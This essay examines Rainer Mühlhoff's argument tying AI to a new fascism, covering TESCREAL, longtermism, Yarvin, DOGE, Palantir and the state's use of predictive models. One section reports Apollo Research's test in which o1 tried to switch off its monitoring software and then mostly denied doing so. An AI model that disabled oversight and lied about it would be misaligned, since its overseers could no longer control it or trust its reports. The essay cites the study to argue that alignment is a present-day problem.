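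Even if longtermism is wrong, AI may still threaten people alive now. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about spending, preventing one of those deaths would cost $12,500, compared with about $4,000 using malaria nets. Both assumptions are guesses, but the comparison shows that someone can take extinction by AI seriously for the same reasons as any other deadly risk. Mühlhoff's objection to longtermism does not apply to this position.

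### TESCREAL

*AI and the New Fascism* places longtermism in a larger family of ideas called TESCREAL, a name that comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Mokre summarizes how the book describes these movements. Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and brains with technology. Extropians believe that intelligent order grows exponentially in human societies, and want to direct human evolution. Singularitarians expect a sudden explosion of intelligence. Rationalists apply Bayesian probability to personal and political decisions. Effective altruists began with charity but, in this account, soon turned to reshaping civil society along technocratic and free-market lines. Mühlhoff leaves out cosmism, the supposed mission to spread intelligence through the universe.

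In their 2024 article *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the seven currents share members and funders, descend from eugenics, and drive the race to build AGI. Mühlhoff adopts this history and also treats AGI as central. He adds that the movements start from a mistake about technology. Kremers (2026) explains in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt* that Mühlhoff thinks locationism makes members of the tech elite forget the data centres and human labour behind AI. They can then credit it with almost magical powers, which some welcome and others fear. Mühlhoff also uses the bundle to explain the industry's alliance with the American right.

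Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument: nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do in every situation. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose, which fits well with Mühlhoff's proposal to make developers state a model's purpose before training it. Their argument is also about AI safety, and it would be a good one even if none of the seven movements had existed.

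Critics have called TESCREAL guilt by association. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory in 2023, and the writer Ozy Brennan complained in 2024 that the term lumps together people with very different views. Some of the associations are real. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later wrote some of the most influential work on existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the rationalist movement, had earlier promoted the singularity. But the label is a poor guide to which policies someone supports, since Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of AGI, while others given the same label are trying to build it as fast as possible.

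The link to eugenics is weak evidence as well. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. But Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who helped create modern statistics, were eugenicists too. Their history is a reason to look for eugenic assumptions in current work, but it does not show that those assumptions are there.

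Mokre objects that believers in these ideas play only marginal roles in the technology industry and the Trump administration. The objection may hold for the industry as a whole, but it understates their influence on AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and several early investors in Anthropic had ties to the movement.

Effective altruism fits least well into the bundle. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2024) that its core claim is that people should make helping others an important project and try to do it well. Someone can accept this and still reject longtermism, the movement's leaders and its favourite causes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to work unrelated to AGI, such as distributing malaria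 nets and vitamin A.

Chappell's defence succeeds against the charge that effective altruism is extremist at its core. It is less effective against an objection the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan made in 2015, which is closer to Mühlhoff's interest in power. She argued that a movement focused on how individuals can do the most good tends to leave political and economic institutions as they are. Effective altruists can reply that they should choose political reform whenever it would help most. But the benefits of reform are much harder to calculate than those of a malaria net, so a movement that relies on calculation may keep undervaluing reform.

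### Does his description still fit AI?

In 2025 Mühlhoff wrote that the picture of AI as intelligent behaviour inside autonomous agents "does not reflect the status quo of AI technology at all". Many AI systems now work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Its researchers gave OpenAI's model o1 a goal and told it to achieve that goal at all costs. The model came across documents showing that monitoring software would interfere with that goal, and in about 5% of trials it tried to switch the software off. When the researchers questioned it after such episodes, it mostly kept denying what it had done.

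What AI can do has also changed since Mühlhoff wrote that AI today is much less about replacing or surpassing human intelligence than about capturing it. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That score is enough for a gold medal, which most contestants do not win.

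Mühlhoff can still call these models Human-Aided AI, since they learned from text that people wrote. But this no longer supports the contrast between capturing human intelligence and surpassing it, because the models outscored most of the students who took the same exam. A program can also practise mathematics without human labels, as it can board games, because software can check a formal proof.

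Apollo's tests were artificial, but they show that a system can take harmful steps that nobody asked for. That is enough to make alignment a practical problem now, so Mühlhoff can no longer dismiss it as a projection into "an imagined future". His criticism of locationism can still stand, because the tests do not prove that intelligence sits inside a machine, or that o1 is conscious or morally responsible.

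His proposal to align companies instead is only part of the answer. A law could require OpenAI to disclose such behaviour promptly and make it liable for what its agents do. But the company would still need a technical method of keeping its agents within their instructions, and alignment researchers are trying to find one.

Mühlhoff's emphasis has changed little. He lists a June 2026 interview with *Der Spiegel* headlined "We should definitely stop trusting AI to do everything", a warning that could apply to agents as well as to hiring software. In the Swiss television interview in November, by his own summary, he also kept to present dangers. On his website he also announces a new article in the journal *AI & Society* that classifies uses of language models by how much judgement and control people keep when they delegate a task. That question applies directly to agents, and he can ask it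 without deciding whether a machine has a mind.

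## How does he connect AI to a new fascism, and does the connection hold?

*AI and the New Fascism*, published in July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term, extended Mühlhoff's argument about power from hiring software and hospitals to the American government. It became his best-known work. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, named it the political book of the year in May 2026, and an expanded edition, about 50 pages longer, followed in June. According to Mühlhoff's website, the book had spent 50 weeks on *Der Spiegel*'s list of bestselling nonfiction paperbacks by November 2026. Pluto Press published the English translation on 20 November 2026.

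Mühlhoff's thesis, quoted in Thomas Walli's (2025) review of the book, is that the fascist potential of the American far right comes from its synergy with elitist ideas from the technology industry, and that AI is the central link between them. He describes AI as "essentially a technology for accumulating, securing and exercising power and control", which makes it useful to anyone who takes over a state. The hope of AGI also gives people who disagree about much else a reason to treat equality as an obstacle to progress.

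Mühlhoff thinks the present AI boom could well end in disappointment, as the booms of the 1960s and 1980s did. He fears that politicians will rebuild society around AI before then. His worry also applies if AI succeeds. A government can dismiss officials because it expects software to replace them, and even if the software works, the government no longer employs the people who might have refused an unlawful order.

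### How he recognises fascism

Mühlhoff writes near the beginning that he does not aim to define fascism, but he later gives three marks for recognising it: fascists reject democracy and equality, are ready to use violence, and use technology as an instrument of power. In the last chapter he calls fascism a disposition of character together with its political effects, not a particular political system. Glösel (2026), in *Tech-Konzerne liefern autoritären Staaten die KI zur Überwachung ihrer Bürger*, introduces an interview with him by saying that the new fascism is more a process than a mere ideology. These descriptions may be compatible, but a disposition, a process and an ideology each require different evidence.

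Mokre, who works at the Vienna Chamber of Labour, objects that the marks cannot distinguish fascists from the rest of the right, or even the right from the left. His claim about the left goes too far, at least if Walli reports the first mark correctly, because a movement that rejects equality on principle is not left-wing in any usual sense. But he is right that the marks also fit right-wing regimes that are not usually considered fascist. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile abolished democracy, murdered opponents and worked with neighbouring dictatorships to hunt exiles, using a telex network. Historians usually call it a military dictatorship rather than a fascist one, partly because it had no mass party.

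Mokre explains that when Mühlhoff lists violence as a mark of fascism, he means violence outside the state's monopoly on force. This fits the crowd that stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but such violence is harder to distinguish from the state's own once fascists control the police.

Walli regrets that Mühlhoff largely ignores a century of research on fascism and relies on essays by Umberto Eco, Paul Mason and Michela Murgia. Walli notes that Mühlhoff leaves out Hannah Arendt's analysis of totalitarian power, Emilio Gentile's work on politics as a mass religion and Roger Griffin's view that fascists promise the rebirth of a nation.

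According to Kremers, Mühlhoff defends his broad concept of fascism by arguing that people who define it narrowly may recognise its early forms too late. Kremers replies that the word sounds urgent only because it recalls Hitler and Mussolini, so Mühlhoff cannot widen its meaning and assume it remains as urgent.

The defence is somewhat ironic, because Mühlhoff asks readers to judge a movement by its resemblance to earlier ones but objects when an employer judges an applicant by what similar people have done. He could answer that a movement seeking power, unlike a job applicant, does not deserve the benefit of the doubt. That is a good answer, but readers still cannot use his three marks to tell which violent enemies of democracy are likely to become fascists.

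### From Yarvin to DOGE

In Mühlhoff's account, neoreaction, also called the Dark Enlightenment, links Silicon Valley to the far right. Its main writers are the British philosopher Nick Land and the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who both reject democracy and equality. Yarvin wants to replace the state with small autocracies that operate like companies. Shareholders would choose a chief executive, and everyone else would be a customer without political rights. In *Patchwork*, a series of blog posts from 2008, he proposed cryptographic locks on the security forces' weapons so that soldiers could not turn them on the shareholders.

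This programme rejects democracy and uses technology as an instrument of power. But it has no mass movement and does not call for national rebirth, so little of it would count as fascism under Griffin's definition. Trump's promise to make America great again fits that definition much better, and it does not come from Yarvin.

There is good evidence that Yarvin has powerful readers. Walli names the investor Peter Thiel and Vice-President JD Vance among Yarvin's admirers. Thiel's venture fund invested in Yarvin's software company, and Thiel gave about $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. In a 2021 podcast, Vance mentioned Yarvin while recommending that Trump fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with "our people".

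Elon Musk is the other personal link. In early 2025 he was leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to shrink the administration. On 20 February the Argentine president, Javier Milei, handed him a gilded chainsaw at a conservative conference near Washington, and Musk called it "the chainsaw for bureaucracy". Kremers reports that Mühlhoff treats this moment as typical of the new alliance. Mühlhoff writes that DOGE took over government offices through "a combination of surprise, intimidation and hacker tactics". re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff* quotes the phrase in announcing his talk at the Berlin conference in May 2026.

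The chainsaw is an awkward symbol for the thesis. Milei, a free-market economist, had already campaigned with one in 2023, and his plan to cut public spending had nothing to do with AI. Many libertarians also want a smaller state, unlike Mussolini and Hitler, who built larger ones.

Mühlhoff would reply that Musk was clearing the way for an "AI state". DOGE did use AI, sometimes crudely. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. DOGE was evidently willing to make cuts before checking them. But it used the tool to assess contracts rather than citizens, so the case is weak evidence of a new form of rule.

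The alliance was also less stable than it looked on that stage. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days. Kremers notes that the government formally dissolved DOGE in July 2026.

### Betting on the case

Mühlhoff's idea of the *Fallwette*, or "case bet", connects his political argument most closely to his earlier work on prediction. An official who wants to stop someone's unemployment benefit has to apply the law to that person's situation, and the person can challenge the decision. A predictive model replaces that assessment with group statistics. Mühlhoff calls this a change from deciding a case to betting on it, and thinks it turns citizens into customers. Yarvin would organise the whole state on this basis.

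Activists have already picked up the idea. In its magazine, apabiz (2026), a Berlin archive on the far right, draws on Mühlhoff and warns that replacing individual checks with probabilities can deepen discrimination.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model, with nationality among its inputs, to select recipients of childcare benefit for closer checks. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back. This supports Mühlhoff's claim that a state can weaken people's legal protection by acting on predictions about them. However, the Netherlands remained a democracy throughout. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. A state's use of such predictions is therefore a poor sign that it is becoming fascist, although a fascist government would find them useful and would try to silence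 anyone who exposed similar abuses.

### Punch cards and Palantir

Mühlhoff's historical precedent is IBM, whose German subsidiary supplied the Nazi state with punch-card machines. In the 1939 census, officials asked every household about Jewish grandparents. Walli thinks earlier theorists of fascism paid too little attention to technology and credits Mühlhoff with correcting this.

But Herman Hollerith had developed the machines for the American census of 1890, and in the 1930s the US government used IBM equipment to run Social Security. Since both a dictatorship and a democracy used the technology, its use is little evidence of whether a government is fascist. The precedent is still a strong argument for restricting the records that any government can combine, because a later government may use them for persecution.

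This is what worries Mühlhoff about Palantir, a data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded. Its software links separate databases so police or immigration officers can search them together. Blätter, a German political monthly, describes such systems as the digital architecture of Trump's migration policy. In March 2025 Trump ordered departments to end "information silos", which would let officials share data collected for quite different purposes.

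Government agencies may also start using commercial data in this way. In February 2026 Ruschemeier, Mühlhoff's regular co-author, wrote about an announcement by the US immigration agency ICE. The agency said it wanted to use private companies' advertising and big-data tools to pursue people it suspects of being in the country illegally. Mühlhoff's study of clinical trials had lacked a documented case in which someone reused advertising technology to make decisions about people. The ICE announcement comes much closer to such a case, although it doesn't show what happened when the tools were used.

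Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier published an article about Palantir in September. In *A New Operating System of the State*, Mühlhoff (2026) explains that the software changes what information officials see and how they come to know things, as well as how fast they work. Ruschemeier adds in her summary that it can remove bureaucratic friction that checks power. For example, an officer who has to request a file from another agency leaves a written trace, and the agency can refuse. If the file appears on the officer's screen automatically, nobody has to approve the access or even notice it.

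Verfassungsblog's *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) similarly argues that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private firms. It recommends open systems subject only to European law. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier doubt that the vendor's nationality makes the difference. They are right about the lost friction, since a German program could remove it just as well.

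Their argument would hold even if nobody involved were a fascist. ICE began working with Palantir under Barack Obama, and police in Hesse and Bavaria have used its software under ordinary conservative-led governments. The spread of Palantir is good evidence that states are acquiring a dangerous tool, but much weaker evidence of a pact between technology companies and the far right.

### Ideas or interests?

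Mokre's most serious complaint is that Mühlhoff leaves economic interests out of his explanation of fascism. One explanation Mokre suggests is that Trump, in his first term, relied mainly on fossil-fuel and property companies, which are rich but have less influence over their customers and employees than technology companies do. Walli also thinks Mühlhoff could have used Marxist theories of fascism to explain the alliance.

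The media theorist Christian Fuchs starts from capitalism in *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, quoting Max Horkheimer's 1939 remark that anyone unwilling to talk about capitalism should also keep quiet about fascism. In his account, economic crises make people afraid of losing income and status. Fascists organise that fear and direct it at scapegoats such as migrants, which draws attention away from its economic causes. Parts of the technology, finance, fossil-fuel and transport industries pay for authoritarian projects, and social media platforms help spread them.

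Fuchs's definition is also stricter than Mühlhoff's. It includes a leadership cult, nationalism, a division of the world into friends and enemies, and militant patriarchy. Fuchs reserves the word "fascism" for movements and societies that organise terror, so he can describe much of what worries Mühlhoff as authoritarian capitalism, though he thinks the boundary between that and digital fascism is porous.

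Economic interests explain some of the tech industry's ties to Trump that ideas cannot. The guests at his inauguration in January 2025 included Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Tim Cook. None of them needed to believe in the monarchy Yarvin advocates to want lower taxes, lighter regulation or government contracts. When the investor Marc Andreessen endorsed Trump in 2024, he complained about the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency, AI and taxing unrealised gains.

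But interests alone do not explain why Musk also supported the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), which offered him no comparable commercial reward. Mühlhoff's attention to ideology helps explain that support, though he does not ignore money entirely. In *Volksbühne Berlin, Red Salon*, he reproduces the announcement for a discussion of the book. It mentions "corporate profit logics" alongside social Darwinism and the anti-feminist forums of the "manosphere". This identifies profit as part of the industry's outlook, but does not explain which companies gain from an authoritarian government and which lose.

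Mokre's point that TESCREAL's followers are marginal in both camps weakens the claim that longtermism and related ideologies hold the alliance together. It does less to weaken the claim about personal and financial ties, which Mokre accepts. Kremers attacked the definition again three months after the expanded edition appeared.

### The alliance in 2026

Other writers on the left have noticed that the supposed allies fit together badly. Blätter (2025) contrasts Musk's rockets and brain chips with the AfD's nostalgia for German soil. In a reader by Chlada, Heim and colleagues (2026), Tino Heim writes about "contradictory alliances" between technology oligarchs and protectionist nationalists. In the interview *Astra Taylor on Big Tech, Fascism and Reclaiming Democratic Power* (Taylor and desikan, 2026), Taylor calls the far right "a fractious movement".

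Events in 2026 support this. The Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026) that the president had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026) that he had later softened, saying "I don't mind guardrails". If talk of extinction helps connect the industry to the far right, it is odd that the most powerful politician on that side mocked it.

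On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. This counts heavily against the version of the alliance put forward by the former technology manager Mike Brock, who sees Trump as a vehicle for Musk and Thiel, because a government that can take a company's best products off the market is not simply acting on that company's behalf.

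The episode counts less against Mühlhoff, who speaks of synergy between the two sides. Fascist governments have often left companies in private hands while making them depend on official favour. But to use the episode as support, he would need to show that officials singled out Anthropic for political reasons, since a government might also withdraw a dangerous model for safety reasons.

The sharing of data across departments, with software that makes it searchable, supports Mühlhoff's case for the alliance better than the White House accord on AI does, because it increases the government's power over people who have not agreed to it. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These companies clearly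 work closely with Trump's government, but Joe Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in 2023, including four of these six, and few people would call that fascism.

### Do effective altruists belong in this alliance?

Musk fits the thesis fairly well and has a direct link to longtermism. In 2022 he recommended William MacAskill's book on the subject as "a close match for my philosophy". Thiel once gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, but has since become hostile to people who want to slow technology down. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) describes Thiel's warnings about an Antichrist in the guise of the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In lectures in 2025, Thiel also named Yudkowsky as an example.

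Mühlhoff's marks of fascism do not fit effective altruists well. The movement has technocratic habits, but it does not propose to abolish elections and has no programme of violence. In its 2019 community survey, 72% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right. A survey of members cannot show what wealthy donors want, but the movement's largest donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has spent heavily to elect Democrats.

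The neighbouring rationalist movement has closer links to the far right. Mokre writes that neoreactionaries soon took an interest in it, and mentions the Zizians, a sect from the same milieu that has figured in several murder investigations. But Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, published a long rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013, so contact between the groups doesn't prove that they agree.

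Toscano extends the idea of technofascism to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom he places on technofascism's "putatively more liberal wing". One can reasonably criticise Anthropic for the power it is acquiring, but calling this fascism requires showing more than wealth, ambition and a belief in powerful AI. Mühlhoff's case is much stronger against Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible.

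### What he would do about it

Mühlhoff follows the British journalist Paul Mason in calling for left-wing and conservative democrats to defend the rule of law together. They would identify and isolate anti-democratic forces. Mokre finds it unclear whether these forces are only fascists or also the undemocratic left, and Kremers rejects such a "firewall" as a defence against the tech elite. The broad definition of fascism also makes the coalition harder to build. A conservative who wants a smaller civil service might defend the courts, but is unlikely to join people who regard the chainsaw as a fascist symbol.

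Mühlhoff also wants democratic control of the AI industry. Walli thinks Mühlhoff forgets theory when he presents stricter regulation of technology as a form of antifascism. In practice, an authoritarian government can also use regulation to reward friendly companies and punish others. Rules for AI companies therefore need published criteria and independent courts, and the state must also obey limits.

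Germany's Federal Constitutional Court offered a model in February 2023, when it ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse large stores of data automatically. Hesse was already using Palantir's software. The judges held that combining existing data can intrude on people's rights in a new way. They did not ban such analysis, but they required stricter conditions for deeper intrusions. The ruling does more to protect the friction that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier value than any agreement about the meaning of fascism could.

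His last remedy is for democrats to describe AI as something societies can shape, and to stop accepting concentrated power and greater inequality as its inevitable consequences. He does not want them to fight the technology or leave the subject to the right. Ruschemeier gave an example of what is at stake in February 2025, when she argued that the European Commission's turn towards deregulation showed the spread of the same story about innovation that had helped Musk to succeed. That November, she warned that the Commission's new proposals would fundamentally change European data protection law, on which she and Mühlhoff want to build their limits for predictive models.
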